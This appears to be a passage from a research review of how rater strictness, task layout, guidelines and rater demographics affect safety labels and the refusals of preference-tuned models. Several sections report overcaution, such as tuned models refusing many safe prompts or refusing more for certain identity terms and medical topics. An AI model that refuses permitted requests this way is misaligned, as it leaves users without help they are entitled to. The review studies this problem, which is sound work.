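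Reversing the order of the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, made most of the language models flag less. The shift was significant for the four that scored lowest on the capability index, dividing their odds of rating a text as more hateful by between 1.31 and 1.84. The largest of these shifts, for GPT-OSS 120B, was 0.61 logits, more than the gap between the median leans of Black and White raters. Asking each question in a separate prompt made little difference to most of the language models, but MiniMax M2.5's lean moved from −0.40 to −1.03. An AI rater's measured strictness therefore depends partly on how the questions are ordered and grouped.

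Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared about 75,000 labels from three older language models with human labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. Whether a model agreed with a person depended mainly on how much people disagreed about the text, and very little on the person's gender, race or education. The small differences between groups also varied in direction. The models agreed more often with White raters about offensiveness and politeness, but with non-White raters about toxicity in one dataset.

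The two studies are compatible because Brown and colleagues measured whose labels an AI rater matches on average, over all the texts in a dataset. An AI rater could be stricter than people about comments on Muslims and more lenient about comments on gay people, and still agree equally well, on average, with every demographic group of human raters.

### Severity that drifts

The models described so far assign each rater one severity for a whole project, or one per topic. But people may become stricter after a bad week, or more lenient as they get used to the material. The simplest way to detect such drift is to estimate a separate severity for each period, as Sachdeva and colleagues did for each target.

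A change in a rater's strictness over time can also be mistaken for strictness about a particular topic. If a rater becomes stricter in the second month, and the answers about drugs happen to arrive then, the rater will look strict about drugs in the analysis. Mixing the topics at random throughout the project prevents this.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add two other kinds of change. In their model, the previous case can affect how a rater judges the current one, and the size of this effect varies between raters. For example, a slightly worrying answer could look harmless right after an appalling one. A rater's ability to tell cases apart can also change gradually as the rater learns or gets tired. The researchers applied the model to ratings of smells, where the order of the samples was recorded, and to assessments of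 health professionals. They did not test it on safety ratings, and many public datasets of such ratings would need better records of the order in which people worked to use the model.

AI raters don't get tired, but their marks can shift when a company replaces one model with a newer one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer language models, each pair from the same company, and the marks shifted significantly in all five, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A shift of that size could be mistaken for a sudden fall in the quality of students' writing at a school, or a sudden rise in dangerous answers in a safety project. One company withdrew a language model partway through the study, so a developer cannot count on keeping the old rater.

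The remedy is to have each new version rate the same set of texts. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest needed about 100. Agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction before collecting the data. An ordinary agreement check would therefore have given some warning, but it would not have shown whether the new version was harsher or just less accurate.

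### What the Rasch model takes for granted

The evidence on topics comes almost entirely from one corpus of mostly English social media comments. Rating a stranger's insult is a different task from deciding whether a chatbot's answer about morphine is safe, so raters' strictness could shift more, less or on different topics when they judge chatbot answers. The method also works on other material. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 small language models.

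After allowing for each rater's severity, they measured how far the actual ratings of each summary were from the predicted ones. Between the three expert human raters and the larger language models, the estimated quality of the summaries correlated at 0.69, but the size of the remaining errors correlated at only 0.09. An AI rater with the right average severity can therefore still go wrong on texts that people find easy. In the full panel, language models had particular trouble judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, while people had more trouble judging whether it was coherent.

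A single rater usually makes too few judgments to measure a lean reliably. By the rough formula used earlier, a lean of 0.35 would be twice its standard error only if the rater had made about 260 yes-or-no judgments on each of the two topics. Professional raters could reach this number, but leans on rare topics would still be hard to measure. If a rater judges 2,000 single answers and 5% of them concern drugs, the smallest lean that would be twice its standard error is about 0.41. Developers can measure leans more precisely for the same effort by giving raters extra texts on the topics the developers are worried about.

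A deeper objection is that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model. When the fit is poor, most statisticians would change the model. Rasch researchers, as Sachdeva and Boudol explain, take a poor fit as a sign that something is wrong with the questions, the raters or the concept, and revise those instead. Kennedy and colleagues merged answer options that raters had used inconsistently and removed increasing shares of low-quality raters. The remaining data fitted reasonably well by the usual standards.

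A Rasch model requires a more hateful comment to have a higher chance of a hateful answer from every rater and on every question. If this holds, a comment's score doesn't depend on who rated it, and future raters can use the same scale. More flexible models, which let questions or raters differ in how sharply they distinguish between texts, don't guarantee this.

But a rater who is strict about racism and relaxed about swearing breaks the rule, because a rater with the opposite standards will put the same comments in a different order. Filtering raters by how well they fit could therefore remove the people whose strictness depends most on the topic, and the remaining ratings would then understate how much strictness varies by topic. The tests are also somewhat circular, since they use question difficulties that are only meaningful if most raters understand the questions in the same way.

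*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against a single shared scale. Ten people each labeled the same 3,000 comments on immigration as racist or not racist. One person flagged 379 and another 1,575, a gap that differences in severity could account for. However, a statistical model that estimated the number of scales from the data sorted the ten people into two groups, each with its own scale of racism, and the two scales correlated at only 0.60. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two groups would disagree about which of two comments is more racist in about 30% of cases. No adjustment for severity would remove that disagreement. Ten people are too few to estimate how common such divisions are, but the result shows that raters can divide this way even within a single topic.

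Mignemi and colleagues also criticize the assumption that all raters distinguish equally sharply between texts. This assumption matters particularly for preference tuning. Suppose raters compare answers on the same scale on which they flag them. If we subtract the Rasch equation for a refusal from the one for a helpful answer, the rater's severity cancels, as constant strictness did in the earlier example. Only the difference between the two texts remains, and the model treats it as the same for every rater. A Rasch model can therefore represent strict raters like Ben, who marked every answer down, but not raters like Carla, who gave more weight to risk.

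A rater-by-topic adjustment also cancels when it applies to both answers, so it affects the comparison only when it applies to one of them. A helpful answer about morphine mentions doses and a refusal doesn't, so a rater who is strict about any text containing doses would mark down only the helpful answer. To predict what raters will teach a model, researchers would therefore have to sort both the prompts and the answers by content. They could also estimate how steeply each rater's judgments rise with danger on each topic, which would identify people like Carla directly. Mignemi and colleagues propose a model with such a slope for each combination of rater and question, but not for each topic.

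## Experiments on instructions, question lists and task layout

Raters who hold different beliefs usually differ in many other ways, so it is hard to show what makes one group stricter. The effect of the task is easier to study because a researcher can randomly assign similar raters to different versions of the task. Any difference in their labels beyond chance must then come from the task.

### Five layouts for the same tweets

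Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, asked 917 Americans whether 3,000 tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All raters read the same definitions and examples. Each then labeled up to 50 tweets in one of five randomly assigned layouts, and every tweet received three labels per layout.

| Layout | Called offensive | Called hate speech |
|---|---|---|
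| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

A change of layout could make raters stricter about hate speech and more lenient about offensive language. When they judged each tweet first for offensive language and then for hate speech, they called 58.5% offensive and 28.2% hateful. When they judged all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language, the offensive share fell by 4 percentage points and the hateful share rose by 5.

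The largest gap in hate speech labels was between 26.8% and 33.5%, a 1.38-fold difference in the odds of a flag. This is close to the 1.42 Sachdeva and colleagues found for the median Black rater's extra sensitivity to comments about Black people, although the two figures come from different calculations.

Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Each layout had about 180 raters. If each rater's labels correlated with one another at 0.1, clustering would multiply the variance by 5.9, and the difference between two layouts would have a margin of error of about 3.3 points for hate speech. The 6.7-point gap is well above that margin, but the 1.4-point gap between the two orders on separate screens is within it. Kern and colleagues, who also allowed for clustering, nevertheless report the 1.4-point gap as significant.

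The single-screen layout produced the fewest flags of both kinds, but the researchers could not tell why the layouts gave different results. The hate speech button came first on that screen, and some people may have ticked one box and moved on. Seeing both options together may also have made raters think harder about the distinction. The researchers suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

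In an earlier experiment, which Kern and colleagues summarize, raters called 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, and only 34% to 35% when the questions were on separate screens. In the later experiment, the single screen produced fewer offensive labels than separate screens did. The effect of question order differed in size. Asking about hate speech first instead of second raised the share of tweets labeled hateful from 39.3% to 46.6% in the earlier experiment, but by only 1.4 points in the later one. A developer therefore can't correct for a layout by subtracting a published estimate of its effect.

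Kern and colleagues then trained classifiers on the labels from each layout, using BERT, a small language model. For offensive language, the predictions of classifiers trained on single-screen labels agreed with those of the other classifiers at 0.68 to 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the others agreed among themselves at 0.86 to 0.90. So the layout affected what the classifiers learned. But classifiers did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from other layouts, which suggests that the effect was small. The researchers compared accuracy and agreement, which don't show whether a layout that produced more flags also produced a classifier that flags more.

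### What a rater has just read

The order in which raters see texts also affects their ratings. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, describes an experiment in which raters judged a tweet less hateful if it followed a more hateful one. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. In another study, raters became slightly less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on.

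Contrast with earlier items could cause uneven strictness if a developer sorts the work by topic. Suppose one queue contains only questions about suicide and another contains a mixture. A borderline answer about suicide might look mild in the first queue, where it will often follow something worse, and riskier in the mixed queue, where it might follow a recipe. Having raters compare two answers would probably not remove the effect, because a grim earlier example can make the helpful answer look less risky without changing how the refusal looks.

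### Asking for a fact or for a verdict

A guideline can have raters check whether an answer contains something or whether it breaks a rule. For the morphine question, the first check might be "Does the answer name a dose that could kill?" and the second "Does the answer break our rule against dangerous medical advice?" A rater could reasonably say yes to the first and no to the second, because the dose is included to protect the patient.

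Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same objects differently when they answer factual questions than when they judge whether a rule was broken. According to MIT's *Study*, a news report on the research, people were significantly more likely to label something as a violation when they answered factual questions. The average difference in labels ranged from 8% for photographs judged against a dress code to 20% for photographs of dogs. The researchers did not test the reason, but Balagopalan suggests that people are more lenient when they know they are deciding whether someone broke a rule. Models trained on the factual labels also made notable errors when judging violations.

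Photographs of dogs are very different from chatbot answers, so the result may not carry over. If it does, a developer could unintentionally make a model more cautious about medicine just by telling raters to judge danger in medical answers by specific content ("names a dose") and asking for an overall judgment on everything else.

### One standard or the rater's own view

Many of these choices depend on what the labels are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive from descriptive guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, raters apply one set standard, such as a company's content policy, while under descriptive guidelines they give their own views, as in an opinion survey.

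If two raters disagree under prescriptive guidelines, one of them has made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer should correct the label or rewrite the rule. Under descriptive guidelines, the disagreement may be what the developer wants to know, and a majority vote discards it. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets follow neither approach. The labels in such datasets mix the developer's standard with the raters' opinions in unknown proportions.

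In one experiment, 60 raters, randomly divided into three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 tweets. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
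|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Raters given the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters asked for their personal opinions, so raters seem to rely on their own views unless the guidelines are detailed.

The figures also imply roughly how many posts each group flagged. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If raters flag a share p of the posts, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)². Assuming that the percentages refer to pairs of raters and that most posts were not flagged, p is about 20% for both the personal view and the short definition, and about 17% for the detailed guidelines. The detailed guidelines therefore changed *which* posts people flagged much more than how many. In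 contrast, the imaginary medication guideline in the earlier example changed how often raters chose the refusal but not how much they agreed.

Detailed guidelines should make it matter less who the raters are and shift influence to the people who write the guidelines. This is an inference, because Röttger and colleagues measured agreement within each group and did not test whether gaps between, say, liberal and conservative raters narrowed.

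Raters still have some influence, because no guideline covers every case and people fill the gaps with their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues cite an experiment on posts in African American English, which raters tend to label as toxic too readily. As Beck describes it, raters gave fewer toxic labels when the instructions told them to consider the writer's dialect and likely racial background. The instruction reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. This is some of the clearest evidence that a single instruction can change how strictly raters judge one kind of content.

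### What laboratories have told their raters

Early preference tuning at OpenAI was prescriptive, but much of the standard was unwritten. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how the company's researchers treated raters as an extension of themselves. For a 2019 project, they gave raters written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made. For a 2020 project on summaries, they defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". When hiring raters for InstructGPT, they checked how well each candidate's rankings matched their own and scored the candidate's written replies to sensitive prompts.

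Examples and hiring tests can make raters agree as much as a written rule does, but outsiders cannot inspect them or object to a standard that exists only in the choice of 40 contractors. Röttger and colleagues count visibility as an advantage of prescriptive guidelines, because people can read the standard and object to it.

The written instructions single out only some of the same topics. Google's instructions for LaMDA and OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT each had a special rule for medical advice. Aroyo and colleagues explain that the DICES raters also had separate questions on political affiliation and on endorsements of brands and celebrities.

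The instructions also differ on how to handle doubtful cases. OpenAI's raters were to lean toward helpfulness when labeling training data and toward safety in the final evaluation. In Anthropic's early dataset, which way raters were to lean depended on the part they were labeling. DICES raters could answer "unsure", and their doubt was recorded as such unless they answered "yes" to another question. These documents date from 2019 to 2023, and companies may have changed their instructions since.

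### How a checklist adds up

The DICES questions show how a list can produce uneven strictness across topics even if each question is reasonable. A single "yes" marked a conversation as unsafe, and raters answered nine items on harmful content (eight specific questions and an "other" option), five on unfair bias, three on policy violations, and one each on misinformation and political affiliation.

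Suppose a rater wrongly answers "yes" to each relevant question 3% of the time, independently, and a single "yes" marks a reply as unsafe. If a harmless reply about medication raises doubts on all nine questions about harm, the rater has a 0.97⁹, or 76%, chance of answering them all correctly, and so calls the reply unsafe 24% of the time. If a correct reply about the moon landings raises doubts only on the question about misinformation, the rater calls it unsafe 3% of the time. The medication reply is wrongly called unsafe eight times as often, even though the rater is equally careful on every question.

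The assumed false alarm rate of 3% is too high for the real data. If all 19 items produced independent false alarms at that rate, raters would have called even a harmless conversation unsafe 44% of the time. In the set of 350 conversations, many of them harmful, raters called only 33% unsafe. Even if all those ratings had been mistakes, the false alarm rate could not have been above about 2.1% per item. With a rate of 1%, the figures for the two topics fall to 8.6% and 1%, but their ratio stays about the same.

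Whether the false alarms are independent matters more. A rater who is uneasy about a reply may answer "yes" to several items because of that unease. If the false alarms on the nine items always occurred together, nine items would wrongly flag no more replies than one. The truth is probably somewhere between this and full independence. Google did not vary the number of questions, so its data cannot show how large the effect was.

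A long list of questions also magnifies differences between raters. If one rater has a false alarm rate of 1% per question and another has 6%, their rates of calling a harmless reply unsafe differ by 5 percentage points on a single question. With nine independent questions, the rates are 9% and 43%, a difference of 34 points. The make-up of the rater pool therefore matters more on the topics with the most questions.

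Whether these false alarms affect a model depends on how the developer uses the ratings. A majority vote among the 104 DICES raters would remove nearly all of them, since 24% is far from a majority. If only one rater judged each reply, they would all stay in the data. If the developer then built comparisons that ranked an unflagged refusal above a flagged answer, false alarms alone would cause refusals to beat harmless answers about medication 24% of the time.

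Shortening the list can also lead raters to overlook dangers, because a specific question can remind them of a danger that a general one would not. A developer could instead keep the questions and change the rule for combining the answers, for example by asking for an overall verdict at the end.

### Asking raters to reflect on their own standpoint

Researchers have recently tried instructions that encourage raters to use their personal experience. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 online workers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for a beauty product. The workers then marked the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with a part of their identity, such as gender or class, and explained the connection.

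Some workers changed their minds. One woman first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude people fluent in English as a second language. Others wrote about the limits of what they could know. But several workers found the exercise painful or awkward, and some gave one-word explanations. The exercise took 32 minutes on average for two texts. The study had no comparison group, so it shows how people reason when asked to reflect but not whether reflection makes them stricter.

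In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) ran a controlled test with 104 raters in the US and Canada. Before rating, 60 of them read a short story about a public dispute and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked about their own lives. A language model turned the conversation into a first-person summary, which they could consult while rating. The other 44 started rating immediately. Each person rated the harm of ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a scale from 1 to 5.

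Raters who had reflected gave higher harm ratings than the other group, averaging 3.12 against 2.78, and called 17.3% of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5%. They also agreed with one another less, with an alpha of 0.07 compared with 0.11. Detailed guidelines, by contrast, raised agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

The effect differed by topic:

| Posts about | Average harm without reflection | Average harm with reflection |
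|---|---|---|
| Religion | 2.53 | 3.33 |
| Several identities at once | 2.91 | 3.27 |
| Gender | 2.94 | 2.88 |

The average rating on gender hardly moved, but the ratings became much more spread out, apparently because reflection made some people stricter and others more lenient. The change in the task therefore affected strictness on one topic and not on another, as the first link from raters to refusals requires. But only 24 people rated the set of posts about religion, 12 in each condition, and Munir and colleagues present the breakdown by topic as purely descriptive.

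They had also recruited about half of the raters for relevant experience, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion. These raters' harm ratings did not differ detectably from the others' (p = 0.61). In this experiment, what raters did beforehand affected their ratings more than their backgrounds did. However, the sample was small and the recruitment categories were crude, so the experiment could have missed a real difference between the groups.

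The ratings may have been higher because people guessed, after a long conversation about prejudice, that the researchers wanted them to find harm. Munir and colleagues reply that such pressure would have made the ratings more alike. That would be true if everyone gave in to it, but if only some people did, the ratings would also have spread out. Because the posts were written so that personal experience would change how people read them, the effect on ordinary material is probably smaller.

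### From instructions to refusals

In most of these experiments, people judged short posts or photographs one at a time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on training reward models, comes closer to preference tuning. In that project, the same raters compared pairs of answers under three conditions, using different but similar sets of conversations. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of choices and measured how much its average score on standard tests improved.

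When raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, their choices improved the score by 0.4 points. The improvement was 1.1 points when raters also received guidelines and a description of each task, including how controversial it was and what a good answer should be like, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other language models. The information and tools available to raters therefore affect the reward model. The separate effect of the guidelines is unknown because raters received them together with other information. The average score also does not measure caution, since a reward model could improve overall while becoming more favorable to refusals on medical questions.

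No published experiment appears to have varied the safety guidelines for one topic, trained chat models on the resulting comparisons and then counted refusals. In a simple version, a developer could write two sets of guidelines that are identical except for one extra sentence about medication, assign raters to them at random, and have both groups compare the same answers about drug doses and household pests. The developer would then train one model on each group's choices, keep everything else the same, and ask both models harmless questions on both topics. If the extra sentence raised refusals by 12 percentage points on drugs and by 2 points on pests, 10 points of the increase would be specific to drugs. The developer would have to repeat the training several times with each set of guidelines, as Kern and colleagues did with their classifiers, because two models trained on identical data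 can differ by chance.

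## Models trained on the ratings of different groups

Several research teams have trained models to test whether the make-up of the rater pool affects how they behave. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then tuned separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. If training erased the differences between groups, the two models in each comparison would behave alike.

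### How the groups' ratings differed

Every prompt concerned gender, and the answers came from an open model without safety filtering. One user asked why Australian women were "so aggressive and stupid", and the model's answer accepted the premise and gave their education as the cause. To vary the answers, the researchers sometimes told the model to respond as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or someone who believes in patriarchy.

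Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. Each of the 1,761 answers had about three raters, who gave different ratings about 85% of the time.

According to the abstract, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, meaning that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's. If a woman had a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer was toxic, a comparable man would have a 45% chance. The table shows the other significant differences converted in the same way.

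| Group | Compared with | Quality | Odds ratio | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
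| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

The gap between conservatives and liberals was 27.1% on emotional awareness and 27.9% on sensitivity. The abstract mistakenly gives 27.9% for emotional awareness. Toxicity ratings did not differ detectably by politics or between Black and White raters.

### From single ratings to training pairs

The researchers used DPO, which needs pairs of answers, but participants had rated answers one at a time. For each quality, the researchers treated the better-rated answer in a pair as accepted and the other as rejected.

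Each participant saw five answers drawn at random from about 1,760, and each prompt had at most five answers, so no more than about 2% of participants would have seen two answers to the same prompt. Most pairs of answers must therefore combine ratings from different people, which adds noise because some people tend to rate higher than others.

Ali and colleagues tuned seven open models on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from both groups in a comparison. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings of each quality, so the comparison by ethnicity was limited to 690 per group. GPT-4o-mini then scored the tuned models' responses for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

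### What the models learned

| Ratings used for training | Outcome | Difference between the models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

A difference of 0.049 means about five more answers in every 100 counted as emotionally aware. For comparison, tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and tuning on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083. The gender gap is about a seventh of the full effect of tuning, and the other two gaps are more than half.

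In all three comparisons, the model trained on the harsher group's ratings scored better. Women saw more toxicity in the answers than men did, and the models trained on women's ratings were less toxic. Liberals and White raters saw less emotional awareness in the answers, and the models trained on their ratings showed more.

If everyone in a group rates answers more strictly by the same amount, the difference should cancel when both ratings in a pair come from that group, so strictness alone should not produce a stricter model. The groups may also have disagreed about which answers were better, which the odds ratios don't show. Ties could also explain the results. If men rated most answers as not at all toxic, many of their pairs would have had no winner, and the same number of ratings would have yielded fewer usable pairs and weaker training. High ratings for emotional awareness could have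 had the same effect among conservatives and Black raters. Counting the pairs from each group would help to settle whether ties mattered.

Group differences in one quality did not detectably spread to the other. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). However, tuning on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness also lowered toxicity by about 0.15, and tuning on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068. The group differences may have been too small for any spillover to show, so the lack of detectable spillover is weak evidence that caution learned on one topic would not spread to others.

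The p-values are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from pooling seven models that all learned from the same women and the same men. Pooling shows that the differences are not peculiar to one model, but a new sample of raters might give a different result. Agreement within the groups was low (0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, for toxicity), so no group had a single shared view for the models to learn. The groups also rated partly different answers. With 690 ratings spread at random over 1,761 answers, about two thirds of the answers rated by one group would not have been rated by the other.

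GPT-4o-mini's scores are another source of doubt. They matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time on 50 answers. Random errors would mostly add noise, but if GPT-4o-mini's toxicity scores are closer to women's ratings than to men's, the models trained on women's ratings would score better.

The study therefore gives good evidence that differences between sets of ratings carry over to the models trained on them, and weaker evidence that gender, politics or race caused these particular differences.

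### Scales, disagreement and the amount of data

Ali and colleagues also tested two choices developers make when processing ratings. The first was whether to convert the five-point toxicity ratings to a coarser scale. Tuning lowered toxicity by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, so the reduction was about 22% larger with five points than with two.

The coarser scales probably also supplied less data. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, and "agree" and "strongly agree" form a pair on the five-point scale but tie on the other two. The researchers converted existing ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how people would have answered if they had seen only two options.

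The second test concerned disagreement among raters. The middle column below is calculated from the number of answers and the rate of disagreement.

| Treatment of disagreement | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
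| Keep only unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information, noting that keeping every rating was 53% more effective than majority voting. But keeping every rating also left three times as many labels as majority voting, and about 20 times as many as the unanimous set. The lack of data alone could explain the poor result for unanimous ratings.

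Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both reduce the ratings of each answer to one label, and averaging did much better. Majority voting probably did worse because it works badly with three raters and five options. If the three choose "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", no rating is the most common, and the researchers broke such ties at random. This would explain why majority voting did little better than taking one person's rating. The experiment supports using all the raters' judgments, but it doesn't show that keeping them separate is much better than averaging them.

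### From toxicity to refusal

The models trained on women's ratings may have refused more often, or they may have answered just as often with fewer insults. The toxicity scores do not show which, because a polite answer and a refusal can both score zero.

Refusals were probably rare, because the raters judged answers from an uncensored model, and Ali and colleagues tuned seven models whose makers had built or edited them to avoid refusing. A model can learn little about when to refuse from raters who see few refusals, as in the earlier example of questions about pests. All the prompts concerned gender, so the study also can't show whether the effect of the rater pool differs between topics.

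### Other experiments with the rater pool

*Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017), a forerunner of this work, found that hardly any of the difference between women's and men's ratings passed into the systems trained on them. The study trained simple toxicity classifiers on ratings of Wikipedia comments, using ten resampled sets of women's ratings, ten of men's and ten mixed. The classifiers trained on men's ratings caught 42% of the comments that women had labeled toxic, and those trained on women's ratings caught 43%. For comments that men had labeled toxic, the figures were 46% and 47%.

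Women in that study rated comments as slightly less toxic than men did, the opposite of what Ali and colleagues found. As with age, the direction of the difference may depend on the material being rated.

Other researchers have used PRISM, whose raters came from many countries and wrote their own prompts. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tuned Llama models on four versions of the pool:

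- all 1,394 raters, who supplied 57,750 pairs
- PRISM's own representative sample of Americans, with 230 raters and 9,541 pairs
- a panel of 145 raters, drawn at random within quotas that matched US adults on seven traits, with 5,737 pairs
- all the raters again, weighted by each person's chance of being drawn for such a panel.

GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The model trained on the panel's ratings beat the one trained on the full pool in 61.8% of comparisons, while the one trained on the weighted pool won 52.0%.

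This contrast casts doubt on representativeness as the main explanation. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted pool has the same training objective as the average of all possible panels, so a benefit from matching the population should also appear in the weighted pool's model. Much of the panel's larger gain may come from the particular 145 people drawn, of whom only 56 were in the United States. The panel's model also went through its small dataset about 20 times, while the full pool's model went through its data twice. But the models ranked in the same order when the researchers shortened the training, so extra repetition cannot be the whole explanation.

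Even tuning a model to individual raters may add little. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original raters back to talk to several models without knowing which was which. The raters preferred a model tuned on everyone's ratings to the untuned one, but a model that had also learned from their own earlier ratings was only marginally better. People may mostly want the same things from a chatbot, or the roughly 46 ratings per person in the original dataset may have been too few to learn from.

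Kirk and colleagues also mention that pooled data can carry the preferences of particular groups, because people choose what to ask about. A model can learn the preferences of the people who ask about a subject even if the data doesn't identify them. If the raters who ask about drug doses are unusually strict, a model trained on pooled data could learn caution about drugs from them and ordinary openness about pests from everyone else, even if no individual rater is stricter on one topic than on another.

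### Uneven refusal from one public dataset

One training experiment did count refusals, but its researchers varied the prompts, not the raters. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers to tune three older models that had little safety training. They then tested the models on safe prompts that look unsafe.

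| Model | Safe prompts refused, helpful part only | Full dataset | Prompts with identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

Adding the harmless part made all three models refuse far more safe prompts. Raters of that part had different instructions, but they also saw different prompts, which crowdworkers had written to try to provoke harmful answers. The result therefore can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

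Refusals varied widely by identity term. The researchers repeated each of 50 prompts about discrimination with 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". GPT-2, tuned on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe versions with "African American" and 20% of those with "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the dataset, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful part. When the researchers removed all prompts with identity terms and trained again, refusals fell for almost every term tested.

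Where a word appears in the dataset can therefore produce something close to topic-specific caution. But some of these refusals may have been failures to understand. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". They also read about 4,200 of the preferred answers in the harmless part of the dataset and classified 44.5% as failures, such as nonsense or a repeated question. The models may have learned to imitate these failures.

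### The missing experiment

None of these studies combined varying the raters, comparing topics and counting refusals. An experiment that did all three could extend the earlier proposal for testing a medication guideline and reuse much from these studies.

The prompts could follow those of Chehbouni and colleagues, with the same wording for each subject. One version might ask how much of a painkiller would be dangerous for a child, and another how much of a wasp spray. Poison specialists who had not seen the guidelines would judge the risk, so that the researchers could compare equally dangerous prompts.

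Raters would compare answers to each prompt side by side. The answers would need to include a plain one, a hedged one and a refusal, because raters can't express a preference for caution if all the options are equally cautious. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that existing methods of collecting preferences miss much of the variation between people because the answers on offer are too alike.

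The researchers would recruit two groups, such as nurses and people without medical training, and randomly assign the members of each group to guidelines with or without the extra sentence about medication, giving four conditions. Random assignment would isolate the effect of the sentence, but not the effect of being a nurse.

Researchers should split the raters in each condition into several separate panels and train one model on each panel's choices. Suppose the correlation between a rater's choices within each topic is 0.10, and raters' tendencies to prefer refusals on one topic are unrelated to their tendencies on the other. In panels of 20 people, the gap between the two topics' refusal shares would vary by about 5 percentage points from panel to panel. Ten panels per condition would measure the difference between two conditions to within about 5 points. With one panel per condition,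 the margin would be about 14 points, and the researchers couldn't estimate it from their own data.

Repeating the training on the same data is probably less important. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), five training runs on the same 465 pairs produced models that refused between 40.5% and 41.3% of harmless prompts. That range is much smaller than the likely differences between panels, although repeated runs could vary more with another model or dataset.

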